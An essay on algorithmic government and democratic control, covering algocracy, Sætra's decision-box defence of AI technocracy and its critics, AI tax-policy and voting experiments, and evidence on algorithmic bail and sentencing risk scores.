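# Algorithmic government and democratic control: can efficiency, growth or better decisions justify giving up self-rule?

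## What algorithmic government is and what would be exchanged

Algorithmic government is the use of computer systems to make or largely determine decisions that carry public authority, such as who receives a benefit, which tax return an inspector opens, or whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The idea is older than most of the technology. In 1962 the Soviet engineer Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network for managing the planned economy, and from 1971 to 1973 Chile's government worked on Project Cybersyn, a system with a similar purpose. Since then, tax and welfare offices have automated much of their routine work, courts and police forces have adopted software to estimate risks, and a few governments have begun using software to draft rules.

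Supporters expect cheaper administration, faster growth and better decisions. Critics fear that citizens will lose control over the institutions and rules they live under, and many philosophers think that no benefits of that kind, however large, could justify a people giving up this freedom. Whether they are right depends on what the machine does and what citizens gain and give up.

### Algorithmic government and algocracy

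*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic government as the use of algorithms and AI to assist or automate public decisions "while maintaining human oversight". But it is disputed whether oversight survives the introduction of such systems, so it is better to leave it out of the definition and use the broader wording above, which covers systems with and without it.

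The word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm, comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it in a working paper about companies, *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002). In 1999 and 2000 he interviewed programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India, when many corporations were cutting layers of middle management. Aneesh argued that workers had gained little freedom from these cuts, because software now did much of the controlling. A bank teller filling in an on-screen form cannot put the address where the phone number goes. Nobody needs to order the teller to comply or punish a refusal, since the form allows no other way of doing the job. Max Weber, the classic theorist of bureaucracy, thought that officials govern by getting people to accept impersonal rules as legitimate, but a coded form works without that acceptance. Aneesh's later article *Global Labor*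 (2009) compares algocracy with two older ways of organising people: law organises a bureaucracy, prices organise a market, and programming organises an algocracy.

The philosopher John Danaher applied the word "algocracy" to the state in *The threat of algocracy* (2016). He uses it to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and thereby structure and constrain how people can act within the system. He uses the term neutrally, and an algocracy can exist inside an ordinary ministry with its laws and officials still in place. He worries that people have little part in such decisions and may be unable to follow them. Algorithmic government can become an algocracy in this sense, though it need not. An office that calculates pensions by computer practises algorithmic government, but it would be odd to say that algorithms rule there.

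### Four tasks a machine can take over

How much control citizens lose depends heavily on which task a government gives to software. The loss grows as the task moves from carrying out a rule to judging a case, choosing a policy and finally setting the goals, because each step removes another standard, set by citizens or their representatives, that they could use to judge the software's output wrong.

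Automated tax processing, an example from Engin and colleagues, is a case of carrying out a rule, since the software applies fixed rules to standardised returns. A legislature wrote the tax law that determines whether a bill is correct, and anyone willing to take the time can check a bill against it. Some control can still be lost. A programmer has to decide what an ambiguous phrase in the statute means, and the clerk who might once have noticed an absurd result may no longer see the file.

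Judging a case means deciding how a general standard applies to one person when the rule does not settle the answer. A court may want to know which offenders are likely to commit another crime, and Danaher mentions predicting reoffending from past records as a typical use of data mining. The legislature may have said only that risk matters. The software then determines which facts count and how heavily, and these weights work as a rule that no legislature voted on. In some systems, nobody can restate the weights in ordinary language. Danaher, following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, calls such systems non-interpretable, and a person judged by one can challenge little besides the result.

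A machine that chooses a policy decides for everybody how to pursue a public goal. Engin and colleagues cite predictive policing platforms that determine on their own where patrols go. Suppose elected officials set the goal of fewer burglaries. Several ways of spreading the patrols might serve that goal about equally well but differ in whom the police stop and whose street they leave alone. A city council would normally argue about these differences. Once the software chooses, residents can still complain if burglaries don't fall, but their objections to how the police reduce them have no force unless somebody writes those objections into the system's objective (the goal its designers give it, with its weights and limits).

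A machine that set the goals would decide, for instance, how much air pollution a country should accept in order to become richer, and would govern accordingly. Citizens who disagreed could not point to an error, because the machine's ranking of goods would define what counts as one. They also could not appeal to experts because, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no established science determines which goal function a society should optimise.

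Real systems can fall into more than one of these categories. An agency may buy software to carry out a benefit rule and find that it also ranks claimants by how suspicious they seem. That ranking is a judgement about cases, however the contract describes it.

### What citizens would receive

Efficiency means the same result at lower cost. If an agency halves its staff and begins to refuse valid claims, it has changed its policy, and at most part of the saving is a gain in efficiency. Weber made a similar claim for modern bureaucracy, crediting it with precision, steadiness and speed. Later sociologists, whose work Aneesh reviews, replied that formal rules can become ends in themselves and that informal practice often worked better. Software may do better than paper-based bureaucracy did, but someone has to measure whether it does.

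Growth is the increase in what an economy produces over time. The argument from growth is usually about whole systems of government. Admirers of a government without elections and public quarrels think it could plan further ahead and build faster.

Decision quality is how well a decision serves a stated goal, judged by its results and not by who made it. A risk score that lets more defendants go home without more of them reoffending improves decision quality in this sense. The measure is only as good as the goal behind it. Pournaras and colleagues object that a single goal function grossly oversimplifies a society, and that government by data gives too much weight to what it can measure and may neglect trust, solidarity or freedom. If so, a system could score well while people's lives got worse. A defender could reply that ministers neglect these things too, and that a written objective at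 least lets the public see what it omits. This reply holds only if the public can read and change the objective.

### What they would hand over

Citizens would give up democratic control, meaning their shared and equal power to set, contest and reverse the decisions that govern their common life. Some definitions of democracy require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes it as collective decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage, and a vote for representatives every few years can satisfy that. A country could remain democratic by this definition but lose democratic control if it kept holding such votes while its elected representatives could change fewer and fewer matters.

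Delegating a task does not in itself reduce this control, because the task can be taken back. Surrender means giving up the power to take it back as well. The United States Congress has delegated wide discretion over money to the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses this case to show that such discretion need not reduce citizens' freedom, as long as the bank is accountable for pursuing known goals by permitted means. In another of the entry's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he holds the keys on her terms. She would have surrendered control of the cupboard if she had given up the right ever to ask for the keys back.

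The line between delegation and surrender is harder to find with software, because a government can keep the legal power to stop a system but lose the practical ability to do so. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the system selects people for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it sorts through the data constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With humans out of the loop, it acts alone. Danaher notes that if the system is non-interpretable, an official on the loop may be unable to second-guess it. The official could then only guess when to override it. Something similar can happen when an agency dismisses the staff who knew how to do the work by hand. Ministers still have the legal power to switch the system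 off, but they dare not use it. In such a case, the government has moved from delegation to surrender without a vote.

### What self-rule is worth

How much citizens lose by this depends on why democracy is valuable. Beckman (2021), in *Democracy*, allows that its value may be instrumental, non-instrumental or both. Instrumentalists hold that only democracy's results justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one argument for this view to the philosopher Richard Arneson. Political power is power over other people, and Arneson argues that only protecting those people's interests or rights can justify holding it, so results alone should settle who holds it. A strict instrumentalist would therefore see no loss in replacing an elected government with a machine that reliably produced better results.

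Others think democracy has non-instrumental value, meaning that self-rule is worth something apart from the quality of its results. Peter Singer argues that when people who must live together disagree about how to do so, each has a claim to decide, and an equal say is a fair compromise between these claims. On this view, citizens lose something of value when a machine takes over, even if every decision improves. They could still accept the machine if they judged the loss worth bearing, which depends on how much they value democracy for its own sake.

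One thing people may lose is freedom, which philosophers understand in at least three ways. Under non-interference, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Non-domination is more demanding because it requires that people not be subject to a power that could interfere with them without their control. A ruler who leaves everyone in peace but could stop doing so tomorrow violates it. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) extends the requirement to "even a benevolent other".

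Collective self-determination is a people's freedom to shape the institutions and rules it lives under. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar says it requires enough people to actually shape the world in accordance with their values. In *Lecture I* (2024), he argues that democratic institutions are what collective self-determination consists in, not just a means to it. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a political community could exercise the same freedom by choosing undemocratic institutions.

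A welfare system can protect one of these freedoms without protecting the others. Suppose it pays everyone correctly and interferes with nobody. Claimants are still dominated if a minister can secretly change its settings at will. Making the settings impossible to change would end the minister's domination, but the people living under the system would no longer shape its rules. Lazar gives another reason to distinguish these ideas in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He objects that non-domination combines several distinct concerns in one value, and argues that philosophers can explain more by treating liberty, equality and collective self-determination separately.

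### Four meanings of "not tradeable"

In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher describes two ways to resist the claim that the gains from algorithmic policy-making outweigh the losses. Opponents can argue that participation and autonomy are worth more than the gains, or that a moral constraint forbids the exchange regardless of how the gains and losses compare. Danaher finds the first argument more promising. It accepts that control is tradeable but holds that the gains on offer are too small to justify the trade. The stronger claim, that democratic control is not tradeable, can mean four different things.

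It can mean that control ranks above all the other goods. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters are the same. If control has lexical priority over wealth, a society with more control is better than one with less, however rich the society with less control is, and wealth matters only when comparing societies with equal control. John Rawls's ranking of the basic liberties above economic gains is the best-known example.

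It can mean that control and the benefits cannot be measured on a common scale, which is usually called incommensurability. On this view, no amount of money, or of anything else, expresses what control is worth, so a calculation of net benefit cannot include it. This does not imply that control ranks above prosperity. People may still have to choose between them, as they do between a friendship and a career, but they cannot settle the choice by adding up gains and losses.

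It can also mean that control is not ours to give away. A right is inalienable if its holder has no authority to transfer it, even willingly and however much is offered in return. A further difficulty is that democratic control belongs to many people at once, including those who vote against the exchange and those born after it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hold that even a proper majority vote may not strip part of the population of its democratic rights.

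Finally, it can mean that citizens need control to secure the promised benefits. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. The explanation is that politicians who face elections and newspapers have a reason to respond when poor people go hungry. If the benefits of algorithmic government depend on similar pressure, citizens who trade control for those benefits also give up their means of making the government deliver them. An instrumentalist can accept this argument because it concerns what causes governments to deliver benefits, not whether self-rule is valuable in itself. Because the argument is causal, evidence can also defeat it. If a government kept delivering the benefits for generations after escaping its citizens' control, that would count against this argument but not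 against the other three claims.

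## A decision box that makes better policy than people

The simplest way to test whether better decisions could justify giving up control is to assume that the decisions would certainly be better. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, does this with a thought experiment in which a society discovers a box of unknown origin. People enter goals and constraints, and the box returns policies. Rigorous tests have shown that these policies meet the goals significantly better than those of human experts, and nobody has yet found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box reaches its answers, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

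Sætra calls this device the "magical decision box" and lets it stand in for a future AI. He did not think that the AI of 2020 could do the job, and he asks readers to treat his paper as void until some machine can. His argument for using the box has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
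2. The society should implement the policies that do best by that test.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

He provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. He calls such a system a technocracy, meaning rule by those with technical expertise, but in his version politicians or the people choose society's goals and the AI works out how to achieve them. He does not assume from the start that democracy is valuable, because that would automatically rule out every alternative.

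The conclusion goes further than the premises, which are about what policies a society should implement, not who should have the power to implement them. A parliament could ask the box for proposals, debate them and pass the best ones, and all three premises could still be true of that country. The conclusion that the box should rule requires a further premise, that whoever finds the best policy should also decide.

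### Five objections and the conditions for using the box

Some people, following Aristotle, think that human beings need political activity to live well. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are politically active now. He adds that more people might be able to follow politics and join in if it dealt only with fundamental values.

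He states the legitimacy objection as a prediction that people will not consider a government legitimate if they take no part in it. He replies that modern states already leave most decisions to a few people, and that under the box everyone would be equally free to debate values and equally excluded from making policy. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. But such evidence can show only that people would accept the system. People can accept a ruler who has no right to rule, so their acceptance does not settle whether the government is legitimate.

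Sætra considers the objection that computers cannot be moral and so should not decide matters that affect people's wellbeing. He answers that this would also rule out driverless cars, brake assistance and software that detects fraud. He thinks the real issue is who is accountable for the results, and he suggests making the machine's producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to supervise it.

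His answer on transparency is less convincing. He says that politicians do not understand their economists' reasoning either, and that citizens can judge the box by its results. He adds that a system is by definition transparent if nobody hides anything about it, even if nobody can follow it. Access to the files would satisfy an auditor who wanted it, but it would not help a woman who wants to know why a new policy closed her local clinic.

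Sætra's defence depends on people keeping democratic control over society's fundamental values. They must also be able to supervise the machine, step in when it fails and scale it back if they wish. He mentions that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many systems trained on normal behaviour. He also warns that most makers of real AI systems want profits, so these systems need closer supervision than a box that came from nowhere.

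The conditions make his proposal much easier to accept, because a society that can scale the machine back has delegated policy-making rather than surrendered it. But they are hard to meet when nobody understands the machine. The council would see only goals and results, so it might not notice a mistake until the harm showed up in the statistics. It could then replace the box only if the country still had people who knew how to make policy without it.

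Sætra leaves one possible harm, the loss of freedom, outside the scope of his paper. His defence therefore shows at most that objections about satisfaction, acceptance, morality, transparency and accountability can be answered. He argues that if no human had made the box, no particular group would have reason to object to its rule. This addresses the fear that one group will use the machine to rule another, but not a people's wish to govern itself, because everybody could lose that freedom equally.

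### The weights hidden in the means

The defence relies on citizens setting the goals and the machine finding the means. One test is Sætra's own suggestion that AI could set speed limits to optimise traffic flow and minimise casualties. Suppose a city gives the box these two goals, and the box correctly predicts the effects of three sets of speed limits. The figures are invented. The last three columns add the hours spent travelling to the deaths, after converting each death into a number of hours. The box chooses the limits with the lowest total.

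| Speed limits | Deaths a year | Hours of travel a year | Total if a death counts as 50,000 hours | Total if it counts as 200,000 | Total if it counts as 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 48 million | **50 million** | 56 million | 72 million |
| Middle | 30 | 49 million | 50.5 million | **55 million** | 67 million |
| Slow | 25 | 51 million | 52.25 million | 56 million | **66 million** |

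No plan is best on both goals. Moving from the fast limits to the middle ones saves ten lives but adds one million hours, or 100,000 hours per life saved. Moving from the middle limits to the slow ones saves five more lives but adds two million hours, or 400,000 per life. The fast plan is therefore best if a death counts for less than 100,000 hours, the slow plan if it counts for more than 400,000, and the middle plan if it counts for something in between. The city can't work out the right weight from its two goals, so whoever enters the weight chooses the policy. That person may be an engineer who needs a number to make the program run.

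Sætra could reply that citizens should set the weights too. He accepts that technical questions are also political, and says an AI's response to a pandemic would depend on how much risk a society will tolerate. But few people have an opinion on how many hours of travel a life is worth until they see what each answer implies. Once they see the table, they are choosing between three sets of speed limits, which is the choice the box was supposed to make for them.

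As with police patrols, plans that meet the goals equally well can treat people very differently. Suppose the middle plan comes in two versions with the same totals. In one, 20 of the 30 deaths happen on the wide roads through a poor district. In the other, the deaths are spread evenly across the city. The formula gives both versions the same score. A list of weights and constraints long enough to prevent all such surprises would amount to much of the city's transport policy.

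The box could still report the options and their consequences and leave the choice to the council, which would keep the gain in prediction without giving up control. Defenders of the exchange therefore have to show that letting the box decide is better than letting it advise, not just that it does better than politicians who have no box.

### Two experiments in machine-made policy

When Sætra wrote, the nearest thing to such a box was a tax simulator introduced in *The AI Economist* (2020). It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe a fuller version in *The AI Economist*. Four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses, and some earn more than others for the same building work. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the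 start of each year, a simulated planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the workers then share the revenue equally.

The workers and the planner both learn. The workers try to earn as much as possible after tax for as little labour as possible, while the planner tries to raise social welfare. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. The researchers therefore phased in labour costs and taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

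The researchers first tried the method in a very simple economy, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had already worked out the best tax. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the larger world with four workers, it beat Saez's tax by over 8% on a utilitarian measure of welfare that gives more weight to low-income workers. On a measure that multiplies equality by productivity, the gain was over 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner achieved these gains even though the workers had learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between years.

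The problem of weights appears here too. On the utilitarian measure, Saez's tax always did better than a simplified version of the United States federal income tax. On the other measure, the American tax often did better, especially with ten workers. With ten workers, the planner's tax rates also depended on the measure. The planner could improve on the older taxes by either measure, but the researchers had to choose which one to use. They could not give an intuitive explanation for the rates it set.

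Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready to be used as real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the policies learned in its simulation for actual policymaking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still warns that the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and assumes people do nothing the simulation leaves out, although real taxpayers can, for example, emigrate.

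Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid choosing a standard of fairness by letting people vote. For *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they recruited thousands of people online to play an investment game for money in groups of four. One player received ten coins each round, and the other three received the same or less. Each player decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

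The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last paid round. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares for everyone and 60.8% against payouts in proportion to contributions. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid people according to the share of their own coins they had put in, but had no reliable lead over that rule when the starting coins were most unequal. The researchers also paid 61 experienced players £2 per vote to redistribute the money themselves, and the AI's rule won 63.3% of the votes against them.

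The winning rule based payouts mainly on the share of their own coins that players gave, so a poor player could earn a good return on a small contribution. Players who gave less than about half of what they had got almost nothing back. The result is good evidence that a machine can design a popular rule for a small and well-defined problem. But the players could not propose or amend a rule, and the researchers chose popularity as the goal. Koster and colleagues admit that this goal could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They also reject "AI government", citing Sætra's paper among others, and would have elected representatives put policies into effect.

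Sætra himself became a critic of this kind of research. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object that AI researchers call their work on voting "democratic" when it is only loosely connected to what democracy has meant in politics and history. In a later essay, *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he still sees some hope in AI but warns that the search for technological solutions to democracy's problems might be futile. *AI, democracy, and the importance of asking the right questions* (2021) goes further than Sætra ever did, arguing that people should look for ways to use AI to replace democratic systems with better alternatives.

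Later experiments have moved from designing rules to helping people agree. In 2024 a team led by Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas Machine" on more than 5,700 people. The system drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* reports that participants preferred its statements to those written by people, and that their views moved closer together. But the designers measured success by agreement, and so had decided beforehand that democracy aims at consensus. A commentary in Communications of the ACM adds that the slow and messy work of dealing with one another is essential to deliberation, and that AI should support that work without replacing it.

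### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher doubts that good results are enough, even when the goals are right. He holds that a government's right to exercise authority depends on both its results and its procedures, and that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding. It therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if there was a good reason for adopting each system.

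Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People used to store similar goods together, so that anyone could learn where things were. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, but the workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. They know what the system is for and roughly how it works, but none of them could keep track of it. Danaher expects governments to start with decision systems that are easy to follow and slowly come to depend on ones that nobody can.

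Danaher argues that a state cannot coerce people and still respect them as moral equals unless it lets them examine the factors behind its decisions. It is not enough for citizens to know that a system is good at catching tax evaders. He sees three obstacles to building systems that would allow this scrutiny. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program depends on many older ones.

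Sætra answers that most people don't understand their present governments either, and that a machine that raised efficiency and left the rest of political life as it was would be an improvement. Danaher does not accept existing opacity as an excuse for more of it. He has the better case on the factual part of this dispute. A finance minister's economic model may baffle the public, but a rival economist can read it and tell a newspaper what is wrong with it. Nobody can do that with the box, so it would change political life as well as efficiency.

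Danaher nevertheless doubts that people should resist such systems. The technology is already everywhere and often hard to notice. Giving it up would also mean losing moral benefits. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office collect the money that pays for public services, and software that its designers have carefully checked for bias might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do.

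Danaher is no more hopeful about keeping the systems and finding a new place for people in them. Human reviewers cannot check a system they cannot interpret. If a system can be interpreted, only specialists will be able to do it, and citizens will depend on them instead. Drugs or implants that improved people's minds a little would still leave them far behind programs that sort billions of records. Citizens could record what officials do, but recordings do not explain an algorithm. They could also use their own AI assistants, though most people would have to rely on somebody else to build them. Danaher also points out that strong chess players sometimes made poor partners for computers because they overruled the machines too often. Merging minds with machines is speculative and might leave no separate individuals to participate.

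He thinks a legal right to review combined with enhanced human abilities might work, but he doubts the enhancements will arrive in time. He also allows that the benefits could outweigh the loss of participation, so his argument counts against the exchange without ruling it out.

A related charge, drawing on the philosopher Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), is that algorithmic rule is a shortcut around public deliberation. For Lafont, people govern themselves only if nobody forces them to obey laws that they cannot, on reflection, accept as at least reasonable. She lets citizens defer to representatives and experts as long as they can still examine and contest the decisions. She rejects blind deference, in which they must obey without that chance. A government that adopts a machine's output without giving reasons asks for blind deference, because it skips the stage when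 citizens could have argued back. Explaining a decision to the person it affects is a partial remedy at best, since by then somebody has already decided to automate and chosen which values to build in. The philosopher Robert Goodin replies that some blind deference is acceptable, and that the question is how much. This seems right, since nobody can reflect on every speed limit, though people might reasonably want a say in how many deaths the limits allow.

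### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Sætra's premises leave out the step from finding the best policy to having the power to decide, which has long been disputed. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that this gives them authority. In a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks expertise can justify political power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, though the crazy or the vicious need not.

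Everyone can see the decision box's record, but it shows only how well the box meets the goals and weights that people gave it. The box therefore seems to pass this test only on that point. In the road example, a resident who thinks a death should count as 600,000 hours can accept all the box's predictions and still have no reason to treat a box set to 200,000 as an authority on speed limits.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the Cato Unbound debate, replied that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* that majorities boss people too, and said that his question can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. The philosopher Mulligan argues that on Estlund's own terms it has no satisfactory answer, because objections like his would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government.

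The best instrumentalist reply is Jason Brennan's, which Caplan presents in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others, and concludes that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He does not claim that experts are entitled to rule. His argument fits well with Arneson's view that power over other people must be justified by their interests or rights. Suppose the city's voters misunderstand the evidence and choose the fast limits over the middle ones, and ten more people die each year as a result. The voters' preference for deciding for themselves would be a poor justification to offer the families of the dead.

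Anyone who values self-rule for its own sake has to take this reply seriously, but it falls short of justifying rule by machine. If the voters misunderstood the evidence, the box could have corrected them as an adviser. If they understood it and still chose the fast limits, they may give more weight to saving time than the box is set to give, which would not make them incompetent. The hard case is a public that keeps ignoring good advice and regrets the results. Here a box that decides would do better, and defenders of self-rule must either accept the extra deaths or allow some limit on what voters may choose.

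Even then, the city would have to choose a box. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only if a policy of obeying the expert remedies other people's failings without exposing them to very similar problems. Voters who cannot judge speed limits may be no better at judging which company's box to trust, or at noticing when it has stopped working well. Sætra's imaginary society avoids this difficulty because its tests have already shown that the box is reliable. A real government would have to design such tests and decide what counts as passing.

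## Bail decisions: a measured gain in decision quality

Researchers have come closest to testing a real decision box in the courts that set bail. Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may wait for trial at home. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return to court, demand cash bail (a deposit the defendant loses by not returning) or, in some cases, order detention. Defendants who cannot pay usually wait in jail. The decision depends heavily on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so better predictions could improve it.

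In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to measure how much an algorithm could improve bail decisions. They built a prediction model from a large set of New York City cases heard between 2008 and 2013. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small flowcharts, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used only information the judge also had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, and excluded race, ethnicity and gender.

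In a simulation, the researchers let the model decide whom to release. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers use "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates, which they first trained the model to predict because New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. They report that the results also hold for other outcomes, including rearrest.

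### How to compare a model with a judge

The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the model would release a man whom the judge jailed, court records cannot show whether the model was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes we can observe.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using the differences between judges. Within a courthouse, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and the strict judges release 70. The researchers can take the 85, whose behaviour after release is on record, and use the model to select the 15 with the highest predicted risk for jail. They can then compare the remaining 70 with the 70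 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the model's 70 missed court, the model's selection was better. The method showed that the extra defendants jailed by strict judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being simply the next-riskiest.

This comparison can test only the effect of jailing more defendants, not of releasing those the judges jailed. To simulate replacing all the judges' decisions, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using released defendants with similar records. The estimate will be too favourable if judges noticed warning signs that the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The headline figures therefore rest on a stronger assumption than the comparison between lenient and strict judges does.

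The economist Ashesh Rambachan independently estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. This makes a sizeable gain plausible but does not confirm the exact percentages.

### Two thresholds for 1,000 defendants

A court cannot have both 25% less crime and 42% fewer people in jail, because each figure comes from using the whole improvement in prediction for one goal. The model ranks defendants by risk, and somebody has to decide how high the risk must be to jail a defendant.

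In this example, judges release 750 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released miss a court date. These starting figures and the two thresholds are invented, but the table's lower rows apply the New York percentages, rounded to 25% and 42%.

| Who goes home | Released | Jailed | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the judges choose | 750 | 250 | 120 |
| Everyone with a predicted risk below 25% | 750 | 250 | 90 |
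| Everyone with a predicted risk below 33% | 855 | 145 | 120 |

Compared with the judges, one threshold lowers the jailing rate without changing the rate of missed court dates, and the other does the reverse. A threshold between the two would lower both rates. On these two outcomes, people can therefore agree that the model improves on the judges even if they disagree about how bad jail and missed court dates are. They could not agree in this way about the simulated taxes discussed earlier, because the best policy there depended on how welfare was measured.

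The agreement does not extend to the choice of threshold. Raising it from 25% to 33% sends 105 more people home, of whom 30 miss court and 75 do not. At the lower threshold, the court jails all 105 to prevent those 30 missed dates, or three and a half people per missed date. A citizen who would jail five people to prevent one missed date should prefer the lower threshold, and one who would jail no more than two should prefer the higher. More data would make the predictions more accurate but would not settle that disagreement.

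As with the speed limits, whoever sets the weight chooses the policy. But here so much of the disagreement is about this one number that a legislature could use the table to debate it, and change it later without rebuilding the model.

### What the measure of success leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, such as violence in particular or racial inequality. They checked both and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. This answers part of the objection, but it also adds to the political choices, because a government has to decide which racial disparities to count and how much weight to give them.

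Other omissions are harder to repair. The simulation counts every jailed person the same, whether she loses a week or also loses her job and then her home. According to an opinion article in The Hill, people detained before trial are more likely to plead guilty and receive long sentences. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because heavier policing of a neighbourhood can lead to more arrests there for the same behaviour. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that Wisconsin law directs judges to consider a defendant's ties to the community as well as the risks. A judge who released a slightly riskier defendant because of those ties would be following the legislature's instructions but would score worse on a test of prediction.

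Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, make a more basic criticism of risk scores. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. It gives no information about whether bail would change that. They divide defendants into four types:

- "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested under either decision.
- "Preventable" cases would be rearrested only if released without bail.
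- "Hopeless" cases would be rearrested either way.
- "Backlash" cases would be rearrested only if the judge demanded bail.

A risk score gives high rankings both to people whose crimes bail would prevent and to people who would offend either way, although bail achieves something only for the first group. It ranks people who would offend only because of bail as low risks, so a judge who relies on it gets no warning of that harm. Imai and colleagues propose scores that take account of both possible outcomes, though they have not built one for any court. Users of such a score could also factor in regret, so that jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway counts as worse than jailing someone whose crime it prevented. The criticism of risk scores has less force when the only goal is to prevent missed court dates before trial and the alternative to release is jail, because a person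 in jail cannot fail to appear in the same way, but it has more force when officials use scores to reduce crime over several years.

### What happened when judges received scores

The New York simulation assumed that the model's choices took effect. Real courts have mostly given judges scores and let them decide, and the results have been much smaller.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among defendants with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the study behind these figures, found only a small increase in the number of people who got out of jail before trial, while missed court dates and pretrial crime also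 rose. She also found that both sides of the debate had claimed far more than the evidence supported, since almost nobody had measured the tools' effects once judges had them.

Virginia uses risk assessment in sentencing to help judges decide whether convicted offenders need to go to prison. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported little or no effect on incarceration rates and wide variation between judges. Their fuller study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that Virginia's judges did change their sentences in response to the scores, but it detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that they were pursuing other goals. *Judging Risk* also found that use of risk assessment in Virginia varied widely, and a survey of judges found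 them divided over whether it belongs in sentencing.

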